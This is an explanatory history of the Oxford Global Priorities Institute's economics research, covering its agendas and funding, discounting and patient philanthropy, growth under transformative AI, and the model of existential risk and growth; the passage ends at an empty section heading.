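# The Global Priorities Institute's attempt to build global priorities economics

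## What the institute was and how its economics began, 2017–2022

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its researchers studied how to use limited resources to do the most good, judged impartially, which they called global priorities research. GPI's first researchers were all philosophers, but its founders wanted economists from the start. Global priorities economics is the part of the subject that uses economists' tools, such as models of growth, saving and risk.

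Not everyone who published through the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) worked there. Its final list of publications uses one mark for staff and another for research affiliates, academics who had a job elsewhere and a formal tie to the institute. Authors who had only placed a paper in its working paper series have no mark. Of the two names that come up most often in the economics, Philip Trammell is listed as an affiliate and Leopold Aschenbrenner as an outside author.

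GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director from 2017 to 2022, according to IAI's *Hilary Greaves*. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, joined her as a researcher, and Michelle Hutchinson, who had a doctorate in applied ethics, handled operations. In a December 2017 interview, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), Hutchinson described an institute that barely existed. The neighbouring Future of Humanity Institute still officially employed Greaves. A third philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, was due in January, and a couple of economists came to workshops as outside associates.

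Greaves and MacAskill (2017) still had large ambitions in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*. They wanted to develop the movement's ideas with academic rigour, win acceptance for them across academia, and get academics working on the questions the movement cared about.

Most of the money that GPI disclosed came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy first recommended £2,410,953 over five years, including a supplement in August 2019. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute* puts the original seed grant at £2 million and lists another £2 million committed by two private philanthropists. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,298,715, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, lists a later grant of £2,391,333 over four years. The three Open Philanthropy grants total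 about $9.7 million. The first two were for research fellows in "philosophy or economics", so the funder left GPI to decide how to divide the money between the two fields.

### Why philosophers wanted economists

Part of the reason was reputation. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that people might come to see GPI, and effective altruism with it, as "philosophy plus", a philosophers' project that dabbled in other fields. GPI would therefore concentrate on two disciplines and try to do both properly. This was already difficult because Oxford requires an institute to sit inside a faculty, and GPI sat in Philosophy, while economists wanted posts in the Economics Department.

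Many of the questions were also economic questions. To compare a health programme with a school programme, Hutchinson wanted a broader measure of benefit than the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to combine length and quality of life. GPI was planning a workshop for March 2018 on whether the result of a randomised trial in one place holds in another.

Greaves and MacAskill went further and argued that economists had left a whole area nearly untouched. Economic theory, they wrote, usually assumes nothing about people's preferences except that they are consistent, or else assumes that people are self-interested. If everyone were instead a perfect altruist, with a utility function that counts all welfare equally, prices might stop working as signals, because what people pay would no longer track what they need for themselves. Economists would then need to re-examine the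 standard theorems on market efficiency. Greaves and MacAskill suggested that economists had ignored this case because pure altruism seemed too unrealistic, so there might be easy results to find. The proposal is clever, though economists could fairly reply that almost nobody is a perfect altruist.

### Discounting and survival

The economics that GPI's circle came to write relies mostly on older economic tools for comparing benefits that arrive at different dates.

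Pure time preference, written ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. If ρ is 1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 37% as much as the same amount today, and welfare five centuries from now counts for less than 1% as much. Many philosophers think that ρ should be zero because a person's date of birth has no moral weight.

The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, someone with twice your consumption gets about 35% as much benefit from an extra pound as you do. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the value of an extra pound therefore falls by γg a year, whatever one thinks about ρ. Adding the two effects gives the Ramsey formula, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

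r = ρ + γg

Here r is the social discount rate, the rate at which a planner marks down future consumption. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and g at 2%, r is 1% + 3% = 4%. At that rate, £100 of consumption a century away is worth about £1.83 now. With ρ at zero, r is still 3% and the £100 is worth about £5. So a planner who cares equally about every generation still discounts later consumption, because later people will probably be richer, but does not discount their welfare. People often confuse discounting consumption with discounting welfare. Hutchinson presumably meant ρ when mentioning a "zero percent discount rate" as an idea that effective altruists already accepted.

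One reason to mark down future welfare survives even when ρ is zero, which is that the future may not arrive. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per unit of time that such a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the probability of survival is e raised to minus that sum:

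P(survival) = exp(−∫₀^∞ δ(t) dt)

Cumulative risk is a sum, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, chosen only for illustration, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Cumulative risk grows without limit, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. If the hazard rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves every century, cumulative risk adds up to about 0.14, and the chance of lasting forever is about 87%. Humanity's long-term survival therefore depends heavily on whether the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough.

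A constant hazard rate, δ, affects a planner's calculations in the same way as a rate of pure time preference, ρ, because it multiplies expected welfare at date t by e^(−δt). But ρ is a value judgement, whereas δ is a fact about the world that people can change, for example by spending money on safety. Aschenbrenner's paper on growth and existential risk starts from that possibility.

### Three agendas

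In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill put discounting at the back of GPI's research agenda, among areas that researchers should know but not directly contribute to as a central part of their work. Other academics had covered these areas well, so one more paper would add little. The economics in the body of the agenda was about altruists. It covered the theory of perfect altruism and how donors should coordinate. If two donors agree on the best use of money but disagree on the second best, each would like the other to fund the best use in full, so that they can spend their own money on their second choice. The agenda also covered when a donor should give now and when to invest and give later, and whether economists' models of job search, in which a worker decides whether to take an offer or keep looking, could help answer that question.

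Greaves and MacAskill included another economic question in the same 2017 document, under the heading of long-termism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future. In one line, they proposed comparing the case for speeding up technological progress with the case for preventing extinction directly. Their reading list for that part included "Life and Growth", by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Growth and existential risk later became the subject of GPI's best-known economics paper.

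*A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) was the next version, released in February 2019. Its four authors now included Trammell and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, an economist who was assistant director for economics. Longtermism had moved to the front and become the organising idea. The agenda gave discounting its own section, kept the modelling of altruism and altruistic coordination, and added a section on economic indices for longtermists. The tone of the mission had also changed. In announcing this version, the institute spoke of conducting and promoting research on the use of limited resources, and no longer mentioned winning acceptance for the movement's tenets. One reader of the announcement welcomed the work on discount rates as practically useful for decision makers.

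By October 2020 there were nine research contributors. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) added sections on economic growth, population growth and inequality, and on forecasting, to *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*. A macroeconomist would recognise these topics as part of their field. Over three years the institute's economics moved from a new theory of altruists towards work in existing fields, motivated by concern for the distant future.

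### Building a staff

GPI began with very junior economists. In January 2019 it announced a predoctoral programme for people who wanted research experience before starting a doctorate. Such posts are a common route into the best economics departments, and they were a cheap way for an institute in a philosophy faculty to meet young economists. Not all the fellows were conventional economists. One fellow's profile, *Gustav Alexandrie*, lists decision theory, social choice, formal epistemology and normative ethics as the main interests. Alexandrie was also among the nine contributors to the 2020 agenda, which suggests that few senior economists were available to write it.

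In its December 2019 update, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) hoped for significantly more progress in economics soon. Its first two full-time postdoctoral economists, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020, about two years after GPI's first postdocs. GPI wrote in its 2020–21 report that they allowed it to begin building the economics arm "in earnest".

Fryxell's first projects there mixed disciplines. Fryxell and Jacob Barrett, a political philosopher who arrived at the same time, were writing a paper on neglectedness, the rule of thumb that money does more good where few others are spending it. The rule works when each extra pound achieves less than the one before. But a political campaign may achieve nothing until it passes a threshold, in which case a crowded cause may be the better choice. GPI also hoped that long-range forecasting would become a main area of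 work, particularly for its economists.

Outside economists were easier to reach. GPI ran three online workshops that year, which drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from elsewhere. Of these, 23 economists and 25 philosophers presented research. GPI also hosted four senior visitors in each field, all remotely because of the pandemic. Two of the visiting economists were collaborating with GPI researchers or pursuing projects very close to GPI's own. GPI also held two annual public lectures, one in economics in memory of Tony Atkinson, a British economist who studied inequality, and one in philosophy in memory of Derek Parfit. Jones, whose paper had been on the 2017 reading list, gave that year's Atkinson lecture.

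Trammell's paper on how patient and impatient donors fund the same cause was the only economics paper among the eight that GPI summarised at the end of the report. Outside authors contributed four economics papers to the series in the same period.

### The complaint of 2020

Some people in effective altruism had noticed the imbalance by then. In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 August 2020, Hilton (2020) complained that there was too little work on how to choose between causes. Hilton wanted to see research on decisions beyond philanthropy, such as how to spend political capital, and empirical comparisons of policy changes. Hilton also relayed an economics student's remark that the economics parts of GPI's agenda "read like it was written by philosophers".

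A GPI staff member, replying in a personal capacity, thought this was accurate and reflected how the agenda had come about. The institute had very little capacity for economics research beyond its predoctoral researchers. It had spent about 18 months on exploratory work in economics and was revising the agenda to reflect that work. Two postdocs were about to start, but the staff member warned that good academic work takes time and that usable results might not come soon.

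The agendas support the student's remark, which is weak evidence on its own because it comes from one person and is secondhand. Two philosophers wrote the first agenda, and under the heading "altruistic economics" they asked whether it is ethical to offset the harm you cause, which is a question for a moral philosopher. An economist looking for a paper to write would have found more to do in the literature on discounting, which they set aside.

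The staff member also said that GPI could gain influence by building academic credibility, producing research that donors and officials could act on, addressing policymakers and the public, or teaching the next generation. It probably could not do all of these well, and so far it had mostly laid foundations for academic credibility, with much more progress in philosophy than in economics.

There was a serious case for putting credibility first, most of which Hutchinson had made in 2017. Some very able researchers would work on these questions only at a university, because leaving academia makes it hard to return. Governments and journalists consult academics, and academics train the people who later run things. Hutchinson pointed to neoliberal economists, who were marginal in the 1940s and dominant by the 1970s, partly because they had built a base in universities. Cryonics was the warning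 example. Its advocates won press attention early and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Other organisations could give donors quick answers, but few could do slow, careful theory. Eva Vivalt, the economist who became director in 2023 and changed GPI's direction, credited GPI under Greaves with creating a community of academics in both fields in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

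I don't-know answers were a weakness of the plan, though.

In 2017, Hutchinson proposed judging the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) by counting its articles in top journals and the published responses to them, and rethinking the strategy if nobody was reading the work. GPI reported in 2021 that it still had no agreed measures of success beyond crude ones such as the number of papers. A project to design better ones had stalled when its research manager resigned. In the same report, GPI worried about becoming too "ivory-tower" and planned closer contact with people who made decisions about giving.

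GPI had barely tested its strategy in economics. Credibility among economists comes from economists publishing in economics journals, and GPI had two postdocs who could start doing that. It was also in a faculty where economists did not want to work. The next three postdocs, who joined between August 2021 and January 2022, were all philosophers.

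## Research on discounting, the timing of giving and growth under advanced AI

GPI had only two postdoctoral economists on its staff, so it relied on others for much of its economics. Philip Trammell, a graduate student in economics at Oxford, worked on when donors should spend their money, and then on how advanced AI might affect economic growth. Two research affiliates, Antony Millner and Maya Eden, published papers on discounting in the top economics journals.

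### Why a patient donor might wait

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money in order to give more later. The argument for it starts from the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + γg, used as a description of market returns. People want payment for lending partly because they are impatient, so the market return r includes their pure time preference, ρ. A donor whose own ρ is zero earns this extra return but doesn't value benefits less merely because they come later.

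In the earlier example, with ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and growth (g) at 2% a year, investments return 4% a year and the cost of doing good rises by γg, or 3% a year. Money held for 50 years therefore does (1.04/1.03)^50, or about 1.6, times as much good as money spent today. A 0.5% chance each year of losing the whole fund cuts that to about 1.3, and a yearly chance of about 1%, the same size as ρ, eliminates the gain.

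Whether to give now or later also depends on whom the donor wants to help. If the recipients' incomes grow by 4% a year, the value of a pound to them falls by 6% a year, and a donor who waits 50 years does about 40% as much good as by giving now. Trammell noted that donors who care most about global poverty often want to give now because the poor are getting richer quickly.

The popular version of the argument used much larger numbers. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) told listeners that $1,000 growing at 5% a year would become about $125,000 in a century. Trammell pointed out that the US stock market had returned over 7% a year for a hundred years, enough to multiply money about a thousandfold, and argued that any reason for spending now has to outweigh that factor. He accepted that doing good would also become more expensive,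 but this matters more than the interview suggests. If returns are 4% a year and costs rise by 3%, waiting a century multiplies the good done by only 2.6.

In an example Wiblin picked out from Trammell's paper, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so someone who buys the land and leases it out pays only about 10% of the price to own it after the first century. Two further arguments for giving later do not depend on interest rates. One is that later donors will know more, as nobody in 1820 could have known that bed nets prevent malaria. The other is that if the future is long, the moment when money can do the most good probably lies ahead.

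In a forum discussion, Trammell said that if the main argument fails, the most likely reason would be that people have no pure time preference and discount future payoffs only because they are uncertain. In that case, market returns would include no reward for patience that a patient donor could earn. He thought the evidence, on balance, still favored real impatience.

### Sharing a cause with impatient donors

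Most donors fund things that other people also fund. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, argued that a patient donor must therefore consider how the other funders will respond. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled the problem as a game. Economists studying joint funding of a public good over time nearly always assume that everyone discounts at the same rate. Trammell gave the players different rates of pure time preference and found that even small differences greatly change the outcome.

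In the model, each donor has a fixed budget and chooses only when to spend it. The benefit at any moment depends on total spending at that moment, with diminishing returns. The patient donor thinks the impatient donor spends too much now and leaves too little for later, so adding to today's spending would be wasteful. In the simplest versions, the patient donor therefore spends nothing at first while the impatient donor pays for everything, and after some date they swap.

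A patient donor may wait a very long time before giving. In one example, an impatient donor has a ρ of 2%, a patient donor has a ρ of 0.2%, γ is 1, and both commit to their plans at the start. If they begin with equal funds, the impatient donor pays for the first 120 years. If the patient donor begins with only 1% of the money, they take over after about 345 years. By the patient donor's own values, a pound held until then does roughly 500 times as much good as a pound spent today.

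Trammell also found that impatience brings a "first-mover advantage". An impatient donor who knows that someone else will fund the later years can spend faster. In the example with equal funds, the impatient donor initially spends 2.2% of the original fund a year, whereas a lone funder with the same ρ would spend 2%. If the donors commit to plans in advance, the outcome is inefficient, meaning that another pair of plans would be better for at least one donor and worse for neither. If they can react to each other as they go, many outcomes are possible, including efficient ones.

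In the model, the gain from spending patiently rather than at a less patient rate grows without limit as a patient donor's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero. Trammell applied this result to policy on donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity. In June 2021 US senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to make these funds pay out sooner. In the model, such a rule can destroy most of what a patient donor hopes to achieve.

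The result depends heavily on the assumption that budgets are fixed. Real governments raise new taxes every year and new donors keep appearing, so the impatient funders may never run out of money in the way the model requires. A fund that has to last 345 years could also be lost before then. If the risk of loss is 0.5% a year, it has about an 18% chance of surviving.

### Objections to waiting

War, revolution or financial collapse could destroy a fund before its trustees spend it. Trammell's general answer was to weigh such risks against compound returns. The interview with Wiblin and colleagues also covered historical precedents, including Islamic charitable endowments and ScotsCare, a London charity that had reached its 400th anniversary. But funds that survived are a biased sample, and when the gain from waiting is only about 1% a year, a small annual risk of losing the fund is enough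 to cancel it.

Another worry is that the trustees' values will drift, or that they will faithfully serve a founder who was morally mistaken. Trammell expected later generations to have thought more about what is good. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of a mistaken founder, but it doesn't help if the trustees come to serve themselves. A patient fund could also succeed and leave one group with enormous power. Trammell agreed that this was a risk for anyone who did not share the group's values, and saw it as a reason for people of all kinds to think about when to give.

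Trammell thought it unlikely a priori that the present offers unusually good opportunities for giving, since there are so many other times at which a donor could give. He did not make an exception even for COVID-19, because most of its damage would fall within a few years, so governments and impatient donors already had good reason to spend on it. In his view, patient donors should wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

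Advanced AI might be that, and if it arrives soon, money will not have centuries to compound first. Trammell's later work with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, gives this objection some force. In a September 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) wrote that the transformation could come within decades or even years, and that modest efforts to understand and shape it were perhaps the most valuable thing economists could do. This is quite a change of emphasis from 2020, but it concerns research effort more than donations, and Trammell still sits on the committee of a fund based on the case for waiting.

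### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

That fund grew out of Trammell's research. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, launched it in October 2021 after nearly two years of preparation. The charity's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* put the starting money at $1 million. The fund is legally part of Founders Pledge. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) describes it as a special trust managed by a committee of people who study the timing of giving.

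The fund now has $3,249,320 invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Its initial strategy is to hold a low-cost global share index fund. The committee, which also includes GPI's former director Eva Vivalt, makes one practice grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund. It gave $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant went to METR, whose measurements of how fast AI systems are improving are useful to anyone deciding whether to keep waiting.

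Founders Pledge plans to make the fund independent after ten years or once it reaches $100 million. On present figures, the ten years will come first. The fund is tiny compared with the rest of the charity's work, since its community directed more than $238 million to charities in 2024. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, no longer recommends the fund on its *Founders Pledge* page. This is weak evidence about the fund's merits, because Giving What We Can now limits its recommendations to those of evaluators it has examined and chosen to rely on.

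### Two results on social discounting

Trammell took disagreement about ρ as given and asked what donors would do, while Millner asked whether the disagreement could shrink. Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (*American Economic Review*, 2020) considers planners who each have a theory of how to weigh the future but admit they might change their minds.

Suppose one planner gives later welfare full weight and another discounts it by 4% a year. Each year, each planner has a 10% chance of adopting the other's view. Both care about what their future selves will value, even if those selves have switched views. The planners disagree sharply about how to discount welfare one year ahead, but the further ahead they look, the more changes of mind they have to allow for and the less their starting views matter. In this example, both end up discounting distant welfare by about 1.8% a year.

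Millner proved more generally that planners who are open to one another's theories, directly or through a chain of intermediate views, agree on the long-run discount rate. They can still disagree about the near future, and the proof fails for anyone who is certain they will never change their mind. The result is awkward for longtermists because the first planner, who began with a ρ of zero, gives welfare five centuries away less than a thousandth of its full weight after admitting some doubt.

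Debates about discounting usually focus on how much we should care about future generations. In *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, published in *Econometrica* in 2023, Eden showed that, in a steadily growing economy, the answer also commits us to a view about the old and the young alive today.

Someone who can save at a market return of 5% is indifferent between an extra £1 now and £1.05 next year, when they will be a year older. A planner who respects this choice must be indifferent too. If the planner discounts at 2%, they are also indifferent between £1 for the saver today and £1.02 next year for a different person, who will then be the age the saver is now. So to the planner, £1.05 next year for the saver is worth the same as £1.02 for the other person, who is a year younger. Compounded over a 40-year age gap, this makes £1 for a 65-year-old worth about as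 much as 31p for a 25-year-old.

Under Eden's assumptions, anyone who wants a social discount rate below the market rate should also want to move money from the old to the young today. If that seems wrong, there is reason to doubt either the low discount rate or one of the assumptions, such as the assumption that the planner has no reason to overrule people's own saving decisions. Eden's approach is attractive because most people have firmer opinions about pensions and taxes than about the distant future.

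GPI deserves credit for drawing these researchers into its circle, but that is a much smaller contribution than proving the theorems. Papers in the *American Economic Review* usually take years to get from first draft to print, so an institute that opened in 2018 probably had little to do with the origin of Millner's paper. GPI has a somewhat stronger claim to Eden's work, since Eden also published through its working paper series. But GPI's first agenda had set discounting aside as well covered by others, and people with jobs elsewhere then showed that there was more to prove.

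### Growth when machines can do the work

Trammell and Korinek's survey of AI and growth is more closely tied to GPI. They first released it in the institute's working paper series in 2020. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in 2023, and the latest version appeared in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

For more than a century, output per person in the richest economies has grown at a fairly steady rate, and workers have received a fairly steady share of income. Trammell and Korinek say this is because machines and workers complement each other. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. That technology has improved by about 2% a year.

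If machines can do everything that workers do, this bottleneck goes away. Machines can build more machines, and output grows as fast as the stock of machines does. Suppose that each machine produces 40% of its own value in a year, that the economy reinvests a quarter of output, and that 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year without any new technology. If better technology raises the 40% to 80%, growth rises to 15%. Steady progress in technology therefore keeps raising the growth rate.

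Natural resources could slow growth from automation, but they account for less than 5% of income, a figure that Trammell and Korinek take from a GPI working paper by Eden and Kevin Kuruc. If the share stays at 5%, automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold. Growth could eventually stall if resources became a tighter constraint, although humanity currently uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

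Automated research works differently, because it acts on the growth of ideas. Write A for the level of technology, g_A for its growth rate and R for the amount of research effort:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well research can be split among many researchers at once. While R is a number of people, β holds growth back unless the population keeps rising. If machines do the research, R grows with the economy, and therefore with A. With a constant population, g_A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises as technology advances if λ is larger than β.

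If λ = 0.75, β = 0.15 and technology first doubles in ten years, the next doubling takes 6.6 years, then 4.4, then 2.9. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings fit into about 29 years. Economists call this explosive growth, though something outside the equation would stop it.

The ratio of λ to β in that example is 5, roughly what the history of semiconductors implies if chip research did not benefit from progress in other industries. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third. At that value, automating research alone would not even sustain exponential growth with a constant population, though it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology by half with a growing one. Estimates for software are above 1, so the effect of automating research on growth depends heavily on which kind of research matters most.

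There are other reasons to doubt that advanced AI would cause explosive growth. Some experiments have to happen one after another, however many researchers there are. Progress may also need data from ordinary economic activity, which extra computing power cannot supply. And firms may invest less in new products if they expect a rival to overtake them almost at once. But Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. Even a temporary burst of research on that scale could bring forward the automation of everything else, and explosive growth is much easier to achieve once both production and research are automated.

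### Wages and the share of labour

Trammell and Korinek are fairly confident that once machines can replace workers across production, almost all of the extra income will go to the owners of capital and labour's share will fall towards zero. They construct an exception, in which machines replace people in building other machines while consumer goods still need labour, but it depends on a very particular mathematical form. If only research is automated, labour would probably keep a positive share.

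Wages are much less certain, because labour's shrinking share of rapidly growing output could be worth more or less than its share is today. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the immigrants' skills differ even slightly from those of existing workers, both groups gain from trade and total wages rise. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, adding more robots leaves wages flat. If the supply of land is also fixed, wages can fall towards zero, because ever more workers and robots compete to use the same land.

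Better robots can also hurt workers by drawing investment away from the tools that make human labour productive. Automation may become worthwhile even without a breakthrough in AI. If a machine that can do all human work can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than a person. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that governments could steer technology in favour of workers forever.

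Trammell and Korinek saw no sign of this in the economic data they reviewed in 2025. Growth was not speeding up, and machines and workers still complemented each other. They did not find this very reassuring, because the usual statistics would give little warning of a boom that starts with automated research.

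## "Existential Risk and Growth", from the 2019 draft to the latest version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a student at Columbia University, began GPI's best-known economics paper in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Trammell supervised him. On 3 September he posted a draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for comments (leopold, 2019). GPI later published the paper as *Existential risk and growth*, working paper No. 6-2020, with Aschenbrenner as its only author.

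Trammell then joined as an author, and he and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model. GPI replaced the old working paper with No. 13-2024, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). A version also became the first of three papers in Trammell's doctoral thesis, *Public goods in the short and long term* (2024). By then Aschenbrenner ran an investment firm. The joint paper's title page gives GPI as his second affiliation, although GPI lists him as an outside author.

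### What a richer society will pay for safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) examined whether faster economic growth makes a catastrophe more likely. It drew on two older papers. Nancy Stokey showed in 1998 why pollution might rise as a country industrialises and then fall once it is rich, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. People who already have plenty will give up some consumption for cleaner air. Charles Jones's "Life and Growth" (2016), from GPI's first reading list, applied similar reasoning to survival. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less and less to each year of life, so they would rather have more years, even if the economy grows more slowly as a result.

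Jones was interested in deaths that individuals can delay by spending on things like medicine. Aschenbrenner wanted to study dangers that threaten everyone at once and that economic activity itself creates. His model economy has one sector that makes consumption goods, C, and another that makes safety goods, H, such as pollution controls or better locks on nuclear weapons. Society divides its workers and scientists between the two. The hazard rate is

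δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. C and H are totals for the whole world, since the danger from nuclear weapons depends on how many there are and not on how many there are per person.

If C and H both double, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). When ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if society never raises the share of its resources it spends on safety. When ε is larger, keeping that share fixed makes the hazard rate rise forever and catastrophe certain. Aschenbrenner thought ε was probably larger, because risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably grown too. He could not find good data on that spending.

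Survival then depends on society moving resources into safety fast enough as it gets richer. It will do so if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. Suppose γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth four times what a person consumes in a year, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year then values a year of life at $80,000. If their consumption quadruples to $80,000, the value of a year rises tenfold under the paper's formula, to $800,000, which is ten times their consumption.

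This happens even if people are impatient. A high rate of pure time preference, ρ, makes a society spend less on safety at any level of wealth, but spending still rises as the society grows richer. The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve, on which the hazard rate first rises and then falls. Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit had both suggested that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which Sagan called the "time of perils", and Aschenbrenner had found an economic reason why such a period might end.

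It might not end, though. Let q be the percentage by which safety output per person can grow, in the long run, for each 1% of population growth, when nearly everyone works on safety. If

(ε − β)/β > q

then the hazard grows faster than safety work can reduce it, and catastrophe is certain whatever society does. Aschenbrenner cited a range for q of 0.5 to 2 and suspected that the lower end was more realistic. With q at 0.5 and β at 0.3, humanity is doomed if ε is above 0.45. The simulation used an ε of 0.4, and nobody has measured it.

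Aschenbrenner set ρ at 2% and population growth at 1% a year. He matched the present to a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a widely used benchmark, with about 95% of workers making consumption goods. He calculated that humanity had a 19.3% chance of long-run survival. When population grew by 2% a year for 30 years, which left the economy permanently larger, the chance rose to 20.8%. A temporary boom, with 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none, lowered the chance by about 0.17 percentage points, because the boom temporarily raised the hazard without making later generations richer.

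These numbers depend on the guess about today's hazard. Doubling the whole hazard curve would square the chance of survival, bringing it below 4%. The prediction is also very hard to test, because the hazard keeps rising for centuries in the simulation. Aschenbrenner pointed out that an observer hundreds of years after the extra growth would conclude that it had made the world more dangerous.

### The rebuilt model

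In the version of 7 December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner dropped the two sectors and began with a simpler case, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. This is state risk, which builds up the longer humanity stays at a given level. Suppose humanity has to get through a stretch of technological development that takes 100 years at the current pace and carries a hazard of 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving it is 90.5%. At twice the pace, the stretch takes 50 years and the chance rises to 95.1%.

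The same reasoning applies when the hazard varies. Cumulative risk is the hazard at each level of technology, divided by the speed at which humanity passes through that level, and added up over all levels. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the total to be finite, going faster reduces the total. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change that. Stopping at a level where the hazard is above zero also makes catastrophe certain, because the risk keeps accumulating. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that throws the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

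Faster progress can still make danger arrive sooner. In slides for a January 2025 economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) noted that this could give people who care mainly about the short term a reason to slow technology down. Longtermists usually assume that the argument for caution depends on caring about the long term.

None of this gives any reason to think that the hazard will fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner added a planner who chooses x, the share of potential consumption that society keeps. The rest goes on safety, which includes giving up profitable but dangerous kinds of production. If A is the level of technology, then

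C = A · x

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here α measures how much the hazard rises when technology improves and x stays the same, and β measures how much the hazard falls when society keeps less.

β has changed its meaning since 2019, when it measured the power of safety goods. Replacing x with C/A gives δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β, so β is now the exponent on consumption, which used to be ε. It also has nothing to do with the β in Trammell and Korinek's equation for research. The new model requires β to be larger than α, so that if technology improves and people go on consuming the same amount, the hazard falls.

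Whether the planner should cut x depends on what the cut costs and what it saves. A 1% cut lowers current welfare in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by about β%, which is worth β · δ · v, where v is the value of civilisation's future. While society is poor, the cost is larger, so the planner leaves x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. If γ is above 1, the cost shrinks as people get richer, while δ and v both grow. At some point it becomes worth paying for safety, and from then on the planner keeps the two sides equal:

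C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, however much people consume, so v eventually levels off. The hazard must then fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). At a γ of 1.5, it halves every time consumption quadruples. That is fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is below 1, v keeps growing as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero and catastrophe is certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, so catastrophe is still certain.

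Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949 and uses a γ of 1.5, an α of 1 and a β of 2, with both ρ and the growth rate of technology set at 2%. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. The chance of survival from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

The 2019 simulation had the same γ, ρ and present hazard but gave a 19.3% chance of survival. Most of the difference comes from when the hazard starts to fall, which is about 25 years away in the newer simulation and centuries away in the 2019 one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the earlier date partly to make their graph clear, and Aschenbrenner meant his 2019 values only as an illustration, so neither survival figure is a forecast.

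The planner also has to restrict consumption severely. Under the 2024 values, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year forever, but the planner limits growth to 0.8% in the long run. The share of potential consumption that goes to safety approaches 100%. Voters seem unlikely to accept this, though they would be very rich by then.

In this model, a permanent proportional rise in technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in ρ. Philosophers hope to get governments to take better care of the future by persuading them to discount it less, but making everyone richer could have a similar effect. Even the expectation of faster growth helps, because a better future is worth more effort to protect today.

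### When new experiments are the danger

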